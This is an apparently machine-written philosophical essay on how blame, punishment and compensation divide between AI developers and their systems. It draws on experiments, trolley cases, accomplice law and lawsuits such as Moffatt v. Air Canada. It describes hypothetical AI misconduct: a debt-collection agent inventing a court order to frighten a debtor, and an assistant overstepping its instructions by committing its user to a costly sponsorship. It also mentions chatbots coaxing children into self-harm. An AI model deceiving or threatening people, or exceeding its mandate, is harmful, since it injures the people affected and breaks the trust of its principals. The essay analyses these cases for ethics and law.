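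Murray and Lombrozo also use their results against the manipulation argument. People tended to deny the killer's responsibility only when someone had bypassed his reasoning, and determinism alone doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning. They conclude that if the argument's first premise is intuitively true, its second is false. Pereboom could answer that a survey measures which differences people respond to, while the second premise is about which differences are relevant to responsibility.

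People also differ in how they judge manipulated agents. In *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, Taylor and Maranges (2020) report three experiments in which a substantial number of participants did not hold agents with a history of manipulation responsible. They conclude that ordinary judgements of responsibility depend to some extent on an agent's history, contrary to what earlier research had indicated.

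### Do people divide a fixed amount of blame?

If people treated blame as a fixed quantity, they would have to take blame away from others whenever they blamed somebody new. In the bank story with the negligent developer, the developer received a blame rating of 82.2, while the combined ratings of the user and the AI were only about 18 points lower than in Study 2. When the user ordered the hacking, both of their ratings were slightly higher with a developer in the story. Most of the developer's blame was therefore added to the total rather than taken from the user and the AI.

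Ratings that add up to more than 100 don't by themselves show that people reject the idea of a fixed total of blame. A rating of 100 means "as much blame as possible", not "all the blame there is", so someone who believed in a fixed total could still give three parties 60 each. But the wording of a question can also push people towards fixed shares. In Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues' *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, 144 people read about an oil spill closely modelled on the Deepwater Horizon disaster. On average, they rated blame at 78.8 out of 100 for the company that made the decisions, 60.8 for the one that installed the faulty rig and 46.5 for the one that owned it, about 186 in all. They then had to divide 100 per cent of the blame among the three companies, and could not continue until their figures added up. Since the same people could do both, a survey that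 asks only for percentages cannot show that its participants think of blame as a fixed total.

(The deciding company's high rating might suggest that people would also blame a developer more than the system that carries out its wishes. But the company had also failed to start a safety device that would have prevented the spill, so participants may have been reacting to that.)

A better test is to change one party's conduct and see whether another's blame changes. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) did this in *Finding fault*, using a game for a team of four players, A, B, C and D. The team wins only if C, D and at least one of A and B succeed. A always fails and the team always loses, but the other players' results vary. The table compares the blame that 61 students gave A, on a scale from 0 to 10, with two predictions. One divides blame equally among everyone who failed. The other is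 Chockler and Halpern's measure, 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of other players' results that would have to change for A's failure to decide the game.

| Who succeeded | A's equal share | A's score on 1/(N + 1) | Average blame for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/4 | 1/3 | 5.75 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3.69 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/2 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 1/2 | 1 | 6.95 |

On the equal-shares view, A's blame should rise when B succeeds, because fewer people are left to share it. Instead it fell by two points, presumably because B's success made A's success unnecessary. Chockler and Halpern's measure correctly predicts the order of all four cases, but the small rise when only C succeeded was not significant. When everybody failed, students blamed C and D more than A and B, although the measure gives all four people the same score. The experiment rules out equal shares but not a fixed total of blame,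 since people could divide that total unequally.

Phillips and Shaw tested the assumption in their manipulation stories, under the name "conservation of moral responsibility". In two experiments with four different stories, how far participants thought the manipulator had caused the other person's act explained their leniency towards that person. How badly they thought the manipulator had behaved did not explain it, as it should have if people blamed the workers less because a scheming government had absorbed some of the blame. This analysis relies on correlations between people's answers, so it cannot prove which judgement came first. But the story about the wrong village supports it, since blame for the workers changed there while blame for the government stayed almost exactly the same.

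Some results do look like the pie fallacy. In the last of the bank experiments, participants read that the AI consisted of a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, they rated the model's blame at 69.9, the tool's at 79.3 and Brown's at 28.2, down from 45 for the same request in Study 1. Only the number of parts in the description of the AI had changed. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over the parts and so leave less for the human, although nobody had told participants that the ratings must add up to a fixed total.

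Murray and Lombrozo found a smaller effect of this sort. When the tourist foresaw Cedric's death but did not intend it, and used no drug, the manipulator's average rating was 5.74 if the killer also merely foresaw the death and 5.13 if the killer intended it. The killer's intention lowered the manipulator's rating even though it came later and could not have altered what the manipulator did. They explain that someone who intends a result will usually find a way to bring it about, so the result depends less on anyone else. This explanation does not assume a fixed total of responsibility. It could explain the ratings, but it would not justify them if Kaiserman's Individualism is right.

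When a new party appears, people therefore add a great deal of blame and sometimes take a little away from the parties already involved, rather than dividing a fixed amount among them all.

### Disagreement about blaming machines

An average rating of about 50 for an AI system can result from very different opinions. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies with 1,153 people on AI systems that make consequential decisions. Participants blamed developers more when a decision seemed unfair, and users more when it seemed harmful. Neither made much difference to how they judged the AI, which depended on whether they thought a machine was suitable to blame. Those who thought so blamed it as much as they blamed the humans, and the others chose not to blame it.

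This matters for the bank experiments, where individual ratings of the AI varied widely around the average. Two jurors could agree on what the debt-collection agent did and what its developer knew, yet one could rate the agent 0 and the other 90 because they disagree about whether a machine can be responsible. Both could still blame the developer heavily.

According to Carro and Lagnado, Minjoo Joo found in 2024 that people who perceive a mind in an AI system blame the system more and hold the human agent less accountable. A company might therefore escape some blame by giving its AI debt collector a name and a warm manner. Under the substitution argument, people would be wrong to blame the company less for that reason.

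### Why a survey cannot say who is responsible

Carro and Lagnado argue that their results conflict with the responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible even when the AI had chosen the crime. But the gap concerns whom we can fairly hold responsible, and people may blame someone unfairly. Both developers in Study 4 were also at fault, so a defender of the gap could agree that they deserved blame. The difficult case is a careful developer, like the one in variant C that tested its agent properly and found nothing. If people blamed that developer too, this might show only that they wanted someone to blame.

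Philosophers disagree about how much such findings can show. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes the traditional objection that no claim about what we ought to do follows from facts about psychology. Even if every participant had cleared Brown, he might still have been to blame. The article also describes a more modest use for the research, which is to expose unreliable judgements. The judgements in the bank experiments are a good candidate, because if participants blame Brown less when the same machine is described as two components, their ratings depend on something other than his responsibility.

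Ratings of causation should be interpreted separately from ratings of blame, because people can think that someone caused a death without blaming them for it. Lagnado and colleagues discuss a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at them. Any of the three wounds could have killed him. The marksmen were causally responsible for his death, but an inquest ruled that they had fired lawfully.

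Ordinary judgements matter more to philosophers who, like Strawson and Gogoshin, start from how people hold one another responsible. If most people came to treat AI systems as fit to blame, the practice these philosophers study would change. The philosophers could still criticise particular reactions, as we criticise a parent who punishes one child more lightly because a brother was also involved.

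These reactions can affect court cases whether or not they are justified. Judgements about legal causation often rest on common sense, and lawyers choose how to describe a machine. A lawyer for the company that used the debt-collection agent might call it a language model, a planning module and a messaging tool, hoping that the jury will blame all three and so blame the client less.

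## Conditions for coherent joint responsibility

A planning module cannot deserve blame, so a jury that blamed all three components would be counting parties that do not exist. Someone who holds a developer and its system both fully responsible for the debtor's loss could make the same mistake, and could go wrong in other ways too. The claim is coherent if five conditions hold:

- Each party is a responsible agent.
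- Each has its own ground of responsibility. The developer created the motive and released the system, and the system acted on the motive.
- Each could foresee harm of this kind.
- The system could have recognised the reasons against the act and acted on them.
- The developer's influence worked through that capacity and did not bypass it.

None of these conditions depends on how responsible the other party is, so they fit Individualism. The influence condition mentions both parties only because one agent can change what another is able to do.

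### Two agents, each with its own ground

Suppose a man trains his dog to bite anyone who comes to collect a debt, and it bites someone. Only the man is responsible, and the usual reason is that dogs can't grasp moral matters. Storrs-Fox gives this reason in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* for a milder case, a dog that dirties your carpet. You might be annoyed with the dog, but most people don't think it is morally at fault.

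The developer, a company, must also be a responsible agent. Collins and de Haan (2021), in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, accept that a company can be an agent if its decision-making gives it something equivalent to beliefs and aims. In their example, if the oil company BP behaves as though lower safety standards will raise its profits, and is disposed to accept what follows from this, it has the equivalent of a belief that they will. To deserve blame, a company must also be able to understand moral reasons and act on them. Readers who doubt that a company can do this can substitute the people who approved the training, and the conditions will work the same way.

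Two responsible agents may still have nothing to do with each other's acts. Collins and de Haan imagine someone who persuades another person to help murder a competitor. The helper's contribution is the helper's own, but the persuader influenced it, so both are to blame for it. If the two had each done half of the murder without influencing each other, sharing an intention or knowing each other's plans, each would be to blame only for their own half.

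Collins and de Haan distinguish the *scope* of someone's blameworthiness, which is what they are to blame for, from its *degree*, which is how much they are to blame for it. Influencing others widens the scope, even if the influence runs mostly one way. For example, the leader of a riot is to blame for more of the damage than someone who enters a shop that others have already broken into.

Collins and de Haan set aside cases in which one agent acts on another's behalf, but the point about influence seems to apply here too. The developer shaped the agent's conduct, and the agent had no say in its training. Both can therefore be responsible for the threat and the loss, while only the developer is responsible for creating the motive.

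### Foresight and the capacity to stop

Another of their examples shows why each party must have been able to foresee the harm. Three adult siblings want to protect the youngest member of the family from a bully. Two of them tell the bully off, but the oldest beats him up. The other two did not expect this or know that the oldest was capable of it. Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a common project are each accountable for what the participants do together, which would make all three accountable for the beating. Collins and de Haan object that this gives too little weight to what the two siblings knew. The two wanted the bullying to stop, but it is hard to hold them fully responsible for a beating they had no reason to expect.

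The developer in variant C resembles those two siblings if it had no warning of what its agent would do. Some legal scholars object that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, even when nobody could have foreseen the particular failure. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that this helps to show that developers have a duty of care, but does not accept that it settles how to allocate fault among several parties. Foresight this general is also too weak to make a developer fully responsible.

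The agent's own foresight is easier to establish, if it is a responsible agent at all. It made the threat because it expected to get a payment. Even if its records wrongly showed a debt, it could foresee that a frightened and confused person might pay money they did not owe.

But an agent can foresee a harm without being able to refrain from causing it. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) describe Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD. Anxiety attacks sometimes drive him to bully his teammates, although he means well and usually tries to resist. His coach praises him when he stays calm but attributes the bullying to his condition. Then Ilari gets a smartwatch that detects oncoming attacks and reminds him how to calm down, and he behaves much better.

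Telakivi and colleagues ask whether Ilari deserves less credit for staying calm now that it takes less effort. He also has a weaker excuse than before if he notices the watch's warning, could easily follow it, and bullies someone anyway. The watch's maker has influenced him and, by strengthening his control, made him more responsible for what he does.

They also point out that such capacities vary in strength and scope. Someone's self-control may be more or less reliable, and may extend to more or fewer situations. A system could therefore meet the condition in a short conversation and fail it during a long task, as the experiments with Mythos 5 suggest. To meet the condition, the debt-collection agent must have had the capacity in the chat where it made the threat, and a good answer to an ethics question the day before would not be enough to show that it did.

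### How two agents can control one act

The developer's influence on the system is the main reason that holding both fully responsible might be inconsistent. For the developer to be fully responsible, its training must have fully caused the loss, not just contributed to it. For the system to be fully responsible, it must have controlled whether it made the threat. But if the training made the threat certain, the system seems to have had no real choice. And if the system could easily have refused, the training seems to have been only part of the cause. So even without a fixed amount of responsibility to divide, full responsibility for one party might rule out full responsibility for the other.

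Kaiserman tests this with three cases. In Trolley, a runaway trolley is heading towards ten people. B switches it onto another track, where it kills one person, V.

In Trolley (Moral Coercion), B faces the same choice and makes it for the same reason, but this time A has deliberately sent the trolley towards the ten people. She wants V dead, has no direct way to kill him, and knows that B will save the ten.

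In Trolley (Direct Manipulation), A has hypnotised B. She sends the trolley down the track and uses hypnotic suggestion to make him switch it. B would have switched it anyway to save the ten, but the suggestion makes him act before he can act for that reason.

Many people think that B is not responsible for V's death in the moral coercion case. The philosopher Frances Kamm writes that responsibility "gets shifted" to the coercer. Kaiserman rejects this, using an argument from Helen Frowe. B responds in the same way to the same reason whether A sent the trolley or its brakes failed. If B is not responsible when A sent it, he is not responsible when the brakes failed either, and in that case there is nobody his responsibility could have shifted to.

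Kaiserman concludes that B is responsible in both cases. Being responsible does not by itself make B blameworthy, and he may well deserve praise for saving the ten. He may also be less responsible than A, because she intended V's death and he brought it about only as a side effect of the rescue.

In the hypnosis case, Kaiserman holds that B is not responsible at all. B had a good reason to switch the trolley, but that reason played no part in what he did, because A was using B's body as a tool.

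There are cases in between. Suppose B is neither particularly ethical nor particularly easy to hypnotise. Neither the ten lives nor the suggestion would have been enough to make him act, but together they are. B then acts partly for a reason and partly because of the hypnosis. The more A's influence replaces B's reasons, the less responsible B is.

In this dependency, A's causal contribution rises as B's responsibility falls. But, as with the drugged attacker, B would be no more responsible if a natural cause, such as a seizure, had the same effect on B. The dependency therefore does not show that A and B divide a fixed amount of responsibility.

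The dependency also doesn't arise every time one agent gets another to act. In the moral coercion case, A could count on B because she knew what sort of person he was, and Kaiserman holds her fully responsible for V's death. Yet B acted entirely for a reason of his own. A influenced him by supplying that reason, so her influence didn't compete with it. Two people can therefore both have the control over a death that responsibility requires, even though one of them arranged for the other to cause it. Even strong influence by the earlier agent threatens consistency only when it replaces the later agent's reasons.

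### Which trolley case does training resemble?

Training a value into the system changed how it weighs facts, so that the prospect of money outweighed the debtor's fear. This fits neither model exactly. A gave B a new reason by changing B's situation, but the developer did nothing to the debtor, who was frightened and confused anyway. Nobody at the company did anything during the chat either, whereas the hypnotist triggered the act herself.

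There is a good case for comparing this to moral coercion. The trained agent still chooses its message based on the situation, and it may drop the threat if the debtor produces a receipt. In the hypnosis cases, the suggestion and the reason compete, so we can ask how much each contributed. A priority on money does not compete with the agent's reasons, because without some priorities the agent would have no reason to write one message rather than another. B's concern for the ten people also probably came from his parents and teachers, and nobody would subtract their contribution from his responsibility.

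However, A left B's judgement alone. Her plan relied on B recognising that saving ten people is a good reason to switch a trolley. Getting the money is not a good reason to invent a court order, but the agent treats it as one because of how the developer trained it. Kaiserman thinks people act freely to the extent that they are sensitive to the reasons for and against what they do. If the priority on money is so strong that nothing about the debtor could outweigh it, the agent has lost this sensitivity, much as the hypnotised B did. It would still compare its options, but the debtor's interests could not affect the result.

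Each comparison fits some kinds of training. One developer might train its agent to care strongly about recovering money but leave it with an aversion to cruelty that can still override that goal. Another might reward threats in thousands of chats until its agent threatens any debtor who shows fear, whatever else the debtor writes. If the first agent threatens someone, it had a reason not to and could have acted on it. The second agent's threat is more like the movement of B's hand under hypnosis.

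It can be hard to tell which has happened. Kaiserman raises a similar difficulty about a man who kills because somebody has threatened him. He may have killed to avert the threat, which is acting for a reason, or the threat may have overwhelmed him so that he killed on impulse. Both may have contributed, and we may not have the evidence to decide. With an AI system, we can at least repeat the conversation with one fact changed and compare the model before and after the training. If the debtor's distress changed the earlier model's response but doesn't change the later one's, the training has probably displaced that reason.

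### Acting together

Two agents can each be responsible for an outcome without meeting the stricter conditions for joint action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) sets out an influential account by the philosopher Michael Bratman. In his account, two friends share an intention to move a piano if each intends that they move it, each intends this to happen because of both their intentions and through compatible plans, and all of this is common knowledge between them.

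The developer and its agent do not meet this standard. Even in variant A, where the developer wanted threats and the agent made one, their aims were only compatible. The agent need not have intended anything about the developer's part, and nobody at the company knew the chat was happening.

Yao goes further and denies that current AI systems can form such intentions. According to Yao, they create a "functional illusion" of cooperation by adjusting to feedback and breaking a user's goal into steps, so people trust them like competent partners and check their work less. Yao's only cited support for this denial is a 2004 paper, which long predates today's language models. But joint responsibility does not depend on who is right, because the two bank robbers who had never spoken had no shared intention and each was still responsible for both robberies.

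A shared intention would not make the group an additional party to blame. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Bratman's theory describes how the intentions of several people fit together, and does not make the group a moral agent in its own right. Blaming a group as distinct from its members requires a separate argument that the group can be a moral agent.

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that humans and machines cannot combine into a morally responsible hybrid agent, which would rule out one made up of a company and its AI systems. F. Allan Hanson held that machines, even if they are not full moral agents, can be partly responsible because they affect how people behave. Christian Neuhäuser suggested that humans and machines can form a collective agent, in which a fairly independent machine would carry some responsibility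 for its part. Hakli and Mäkelä oppose both proposals, replying that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partially responsible.

This reply is convincing, because partial responsibility is still responsibility. An icy road affects how people drive, but it is not 10 per cent responsible for a crash. As Telakivi and colleagues note, even philosophers who think the relevant capacities come in degrees generally hold that responsible agency begins only at a certain threshold. So even if autonomy comes in degrees, a machine with a little of it may have no responsibility. The absence of a responsible human would not show that a hybrid is responsible, only that it would be convenient to have someone to hold responsible.

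A group of people and machines may still be held responsible when its machines are not. Storrs-Fox imagines a future Boeing in which AI agents do much of the work of engineers, managers and inspectors. The remaining human members could give the company its understanding of right and wrong, but Storrs-Fox argues that the company would be culpable for a particular act only if it could apply that understanding to the act, which requires people in the right positions.

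In the debt-collection case, nobody read the threat before the agent sent it, so on this view the company, as a mixed group, may not be culpable for the threat. It might be if an employee had to approve every message that mentioned arrest. The company could still be culpable for releasing the agent, because people made that decision.

Storrs-Fox also explains why we can't always blame the human members as a separate group. The left-handed employees of a company do not form an agent, because nothing coordinates them apart from the company as a whole. If AI agents replaced all the right-handed employees, the left-handed ones would not become an agent just because they were the only humans left.

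Some systems are too dependent on their users to be members of a group. Telakivi and colleagues describe a taxi driver who can find her way around a city only with a navigation app. They treat the driver and the app as one extended agent, not as two collaborators, because the app is not autonomous. The debt-collection agent conducts the whole chat by itself, so it is more like an employee than the navigation app.

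### Principals and proxies

The law and ethics of delegation may therefore be a better guide than theories of teamwork. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) treats an autonomous system as a proxy to which human principals delegate a task. Porter agrees with the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci that a principal can delegate a task but not moral responsibility.

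Delegation between humans shows when a proxy is also responsible. In one of Kamm's examples, a lawyer evicts a poor tenant on a landlord's behalf, knowing the tenant will become homeless. Kamm holds that only the landlord is responsible for the homelessness, and that an act can be permissible for a proxy even if it would be wrong for anyone else.

Jeff McMahan disagrees. The landlord may have a right that nobody stop the eviction, but that right is not permission to do wrong, so the landlord has no such permission to pass on to the lawyer. The lawyer's contract is a reason to go ahead, but it may be weaker than the reason not to make someone homeless, and the lawyer can resign. McMahan's argument is stronger, because the opposing view implies that anyone could make a wrong act permissible by paying someone else to do it.

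Porter identifies two situations in which a proxy shares responsibility with a principal. In one, the proxy knowingly carries out a morally wrong task that it was free to refuse. In the other, the proxy deliberately goes beyond its instructions in what it does or how it does it.

If the debt-collection agent is a moral agent, then in variant A it knowingly carries out a wrongful task. It cannot resign as the lawyer can, but it may be able to write a different message. Whether it was free to do so again depends on what the training left intact.

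Going beyond instructions is more common with today's AI agents. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. A human assistant who did this knowing it was not allowed would share responsibility for the consequences. The AI agent would share responsibility only if it, too, had understood the limits of its instructions and deliberately ignored them.

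In variant C, the developer meant the agent to collect debts fairly, so a threat is outside its instructions. Variant B is less clear, because the developer asked for money and said little about method. A human employee would know that a manager who demands results is not authorising fraud. If the agent could understand this too, it also exceeded its instructions in variant B.

### Six verdicts

The table shows how the five conditions apply to the three variants. In the middle column, the system is a moral agent that could have treated the debtor's fear as a reason to stop, and training left that capacity intact. The entries also depend on the assumptions that having a designer is not in itself an excuse and that the developer in variant C tested its agent carefully on frightened debtors and found no problems.

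| Variant | The system is a moral agent | The system is not a moral agent |
|---|---|---|
| A: the developer wanted threats | Both are fully responsible. The developer intended the harm, and the system could have refused. | Only the developer is responsible, and fully so. It used the system as an instrument. |
| B: the developer wanted money and skipped the tests | Both are responsible, but only the system fully. The developer should have known what the system would do but did not. | Only the developer is responsible, and less than fully, because of what it did not know. |
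| C: the developer wanted a fair collector and tested it carefully | The system is fully responsible. The developer must answer for the loss but could not have foreseen it. | Nobody deserves blame. The developer must still answer for the loss, because it built and released the system. |

Both parties are fully responsible in only one of the six cases, variant A with a system that is a moral agent. In that case, the training is also most likely to have bypassed the system's judgement, because the developer was training for threats. If the training continued until fear triggered threats automatically, the system is less responsible, or not responsible at all, and the developer remains fully responsible.

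The developer and the system can both be fully responsible only if the developer wants the harm, trains the system well enough to expect it, and leaves the system able to refuse. These conditions are narrow but not contradictory. Stringer met them when he gave Omar a motive to kill Mouzone, expecting Omar to do it even though he could have refused. A supporter of the causal-source test would still excuse the system in variant A, because the developer's plan is the more stable cause of the threat.

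The verdict on the careful developer in variant C is also open to challenge. On Porter's account, people who delegate to an autonomous system are responsible even for harm they could not foresee. To escape blame, they must have avoided negligence, considered who would bear the risk and who would benefit, and had a purpose good enough to justify the risk. In one of Porter's examples, a self-driving car injures a child on the way to the supermarket. The passenger is partly to blame if she took the car only to show off a new toy, but perhaps not if she chose it for safety or to reduce pollution.

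By that standard, careful testing alone would not clear the debt-collection agent's developer. The developer would also have to show that automating the work was worth the risk to frightened debtors, and saving money on human collectors might not justify that risk.

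## What each party can be held to: blame, punishment and compensation

The debtor could know who is responsible for the threat and still not know who has to pay compensation, whom a court could convict, or whether the developer may join in condemning its own agent.

### Standing to blame

Suppose the debtor complains, and the developer in variant A writes back that its agent behaved disgracefully and that everyone at the company is appalled. If the agent is a moral agent, this may be true, but the letter would still be outrageous. Philosophers would say that the company lacks standing to blame the agent, meaning that it cannot legitimately do so even if the agent deserves blame. King (2015), in *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame*, recalls a television advertisement in which a father rages at his son over a box of drugs and demands to know where he learned to use them.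 The boy shouts that he learned it from watching his father. The boy may well be blameworthy, but his father is badly placed to blame him.

Todd (2012), in *Manipulation and Moral Standing*, built an argument for incompatibilism on reactions like this. He changes the story of Ernie so that God, not Diana, determines what Ernie does, as part of a script for the whole universe. King sets out the argument roughly as follows:

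1. If God determined everything we do, God could not blame us for our wrongs, even if we met every compatibilist condition of responsibility.
2. The best explanation for this is incompatibilism.
3. Therefore, incompatibilism is true.

A compatibilist will probably answer that Ernie is responsible but God has lost the standing to blame him. Todd replies that you lose the standing to blame someone for a wrong you were involved in only if your involvement was itself wrong or reduced their free will. In his story, God did nothing wrong by writing the script, because it produces the best possible world, and if compatibilism is true, the script did not reduce Ernie's free will.

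King thinks that Todd has misexplained why it seems peculiar for God to blame Ernie. If the reason were that Ernie is not responsible, anyone's blame would be misplaced, yet a neighbour's blame does not seem peculiar in the same way. An incompatibilist could insist that the neighbour's blame is misplaced too, and that God's case only makes this easier to see, but then the argument depends on our already agreeing that Ernie is not responsible.

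King also argues that involvement can matter even when it isn't wrong. In his example, Charlie takes Linus, who is trying to lose weight, to a restaurant that Charlie knows is next door to a wonderful ice-cream shop. Charlie may have done nothing wrong, since he may reasonably expect Linus to resist. But when Linus gives in, Charlie can hardly scold him. King holds that Charlie is partly responsible for the lapse and Linus is wholly responsible, because responsibility for wrongdoing is "not a zero-sum affair". King made this point six years before Kaiserman made it in discussing the pie fallacy.

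Todd's choice of a blameless God creates a further problem. If the best possible world had to include Ernie committing murder, God would not have wanted Ernie to act differently and can hardly reproach him for doing what God's plan required. If God could have made an equally good world without the murder, God was wrong to include it and, by Todd's own rule, has lost the standing to blame Ernie.

King gives no general rule about which kinds of involvement matter, but one of King's examples helps with the three variants. Franklin lends Lucy a rifle, and she shoots someone. Franklin can still blame her if she lied about why she wanted it, but not if he had every reason to expect a shooting. The careful developer in variant C is more like the deceived Franklin, although it supplied the motive as well as the means. The developer in variant B had some reason to expect trouble and did not check.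 The developer in variant A is closest to Iago, who tricks Othello into killing Desdemona and so cannot reproach him.

A developer that lacks standing to blame an AI system can still say what the system did. The debtor is entitled to know that the agent invented the court order, and the company should tell them. But the company may not point to the agent's guilt instead of making its own apology.

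*Theological Determinism and God's Standing to Blame* extends the argument to punishment, defending the view that God could not punish people for sins he determined them to commit, even if they deserved it. The developer in variant A would be in a similar position if it deleted its agent as punishment. It could still delete the agent to protect other debtors, because removing a danger doesn't require standing to blame.

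The debtor had no part in the training or the threat, and so may blame both the company and the agent. If the agent protested that the company had made it this way, it would have a complaint against the company, but that would not rebut the debtor's blame.

### Accomplices and instruments

Criminal courts can convict two people of the same murder when only one of them did the killing. Most crimes have two elements, a guilty act and a guilty mind. The principal commits the crime by satisfying both. An accomplice knowingly helps or encourages the principal, and is guilty of the same crime without satisfying both elements. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, gives the example of a gun trader who sells a man a gun knowing that he wants it to kill V, though she does not particularly want V to die. When the man kills V, both are guilty of murder.

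Kaiserman wants to abolish this rule, which might look like full shared responsibility written into law. One reason is that it ignores how much the accomplice did. Courts have treated a woman as guilty of theft because she held the thief's baby while he took cash from a till, and treated someone as guilty of making liquor because they brought the bootlegger his lunch. Judges can often give a lighter sentence to accomplices who did little, but in England an accomplice to murder receives a life sentence however trivial the help was. In a survey Kaiserman cites, nearly 80 per cent of people thought murder was an inappropriate charge for those who help or encourage a killer.

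Accomplice liability also depends on the principal's guilt. Suppose D hands P a gun and tells him it contains blanks, though she knows the bullets are real. D urges P to fire at V to frighten her, and he does, killing V. P did not intend to hurt V, so he has not committed murder, and D therefore cannot be an accomplice to murder, even though she engineered the death. The gun trader is an accomplice to murder, although he merely sold a weapon.

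Courts avoid this result with the innocent-agent doctrine, which treats P as D's instrument, so that D herself counts as having killed V. Kaiserman finds the doctrine unsatisfactory because P meant to frighten V and so was not entirely innocent, and because some crimes cannot be committed through another person. For example, if D persuades a man with amnesia to marry, knowing that he has forgotten his existing wife, D has not committed bigamy.

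Kaiserman's deepest objection is that it is wrong to convict people of crimes they did not commit. The legal philosopher Michael Moore would answer that accomplices do commit them, because anyone who helps to bring about a death also causes it. A common reply is that some help makes no difference to the outcome. In an Alabama case from 1894, a man stopped a telegram warning the victim that four brothers were riding to kill him. Nobody could prove that the warning would have saved the victim, but the court still held that the man was an accomplice. The developer of the debt-collection agent cannot argue that its contribution made no difference, because there would have been no threat without the training.

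Because an AI system is not a person in law, it cannot commit a crime, and the developer cannot be its accomplice. In variant A, prosecutors could still treat the agent as an instrument and charge the company, or the people who chose the training data, as principals. They could do this even if the agent were morally responsible for the threat, because the doctrine concerns legal guilt. Variant B is harder to prosecute. The developer neither intended the threat nor knew about it, so it has not committed any crime that requires intention or knowledge. Even if the law treated the agent as a principal, the developer would not be an accomplice, because an accomplice has to know what it is assisting.

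Kaiserman would replace accomplice liability with new crimes. For every crime of causing a harm, there would be a separate crime of contributing to that harm, whether or not the contribution passed through someone else's actions. Prosecutors would then not have to decide whether the debt-collection agent was a principal or an instrument. But courts would have to judge how much each party contributed, and philosophers disagree about that even in the case of two assassins and a hardy victim.

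### Recovering the $40,000

Suppose the law allowed the debtor to sue the agent as well as the developer, and the debtor won against both. Under joint and several liability, the debtor could collect the $40,000 from either, but only once. Whichever paid could then ask the other for a contribution, and the debtor would not have to wait while they argued about their shares.

If the agent owns nothing, the developer pays all the compensation, and its claim against the agent for a share is worthless. Under joint and several liability, the risk that one wrongdoer cannot pay therefore falls on the other wrongdoer rather than the victim.

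In "Partial Liability" (2017), Kaiserman proposed a different rule, under which a defendant owes compensation only to the degree that its wrongdoing contributed to the loss. The reasoning comes from corrective justice, the idea that people must repair the harm they wrongfully cause. On this view, an arsonist should not have to pay for what lightning or another person contributed to the fire.

How much this would cost the debtor depends on whether the training was a full cause of the loss. If it was, as Kaiserman's account suggests for variants A and B, the developer owes the full amount. Suppose instead a court saw the training and the agent's decision as parts of a single joint cause, with contributions of 0.82 and 0.18.

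| Rule | Most the developer can owe | Most the agent can owe | What the debtor receives if the agent has no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Partial liability, each a full cause | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Partial liability, contributions of 0.82 and 0.18 | $32,800 | $7,200 | $32,800 |

In the last row, the debtor is $7,200 short. Kaiserman's rule is attractive when a minor wrongdoer would otherwise have to pay for a major one who has gone bankrupt. It is much less attractive here, because the developer created the AI system that cannot pay and decided that it would own nothing.

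Legal systems mix these rules. Under a ballot measure Californians approved in 1986, defendants remain jointly liable for economic losses, such as the $40,000, but each pays only its own share of non-economic damages, such as compensation for the debtor's fear.

### What courts and legislatures have decided

Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that travellers could apply for a bereavement discount after their trip. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal in British Columbia called this argument "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

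California has since ruled out a similar defence by statute. Assembly Bill 316 added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code, which bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the alleged harm. According to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), the bill became law on 13 October 2025, after a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0. The law firm Baker Botts gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

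The new section does not make developers liable for everything their systems do. The debtor would still have to prove negligence, fraud or some other recognised wrong. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. They can also point to the comparative fault of other people or organisations, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The careful developer in variant C could therefore argue that it could not have foreseen the threat. The developer in variant B would have to explain why it skipped the tests.

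Neither of them could argue in defence that the agent made its own decision, even if it did. Kaiserman's Individualism supports this, since on that view the agent's responsibility would not reduce the developer's. It is still unclear how judges will separate the banned defence from permitted evidence about causation. A lawyer might say that the agent's unexpected choice broke the causal chain, which is close to saying that it acted autonomously.

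In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, refers to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best known of the lawsuits about such deaths. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after months of talking to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. She sued the company behind the app, along with other companies and people, but not the chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims, so she could argue that the app was a defective product. The judge also let her pursue Google for its alleged part in developing the technology. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided who was responsible.

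In November 2025, OpenAI responded to a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, another teenager who had killed himself, by arguing that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. AB 316 does not prevent this argument, because the user is a person, not the AI system. But if Individualism is correct, a user's misuse matters only when it shows that the company contributed less to a death or could not have foreseen it.

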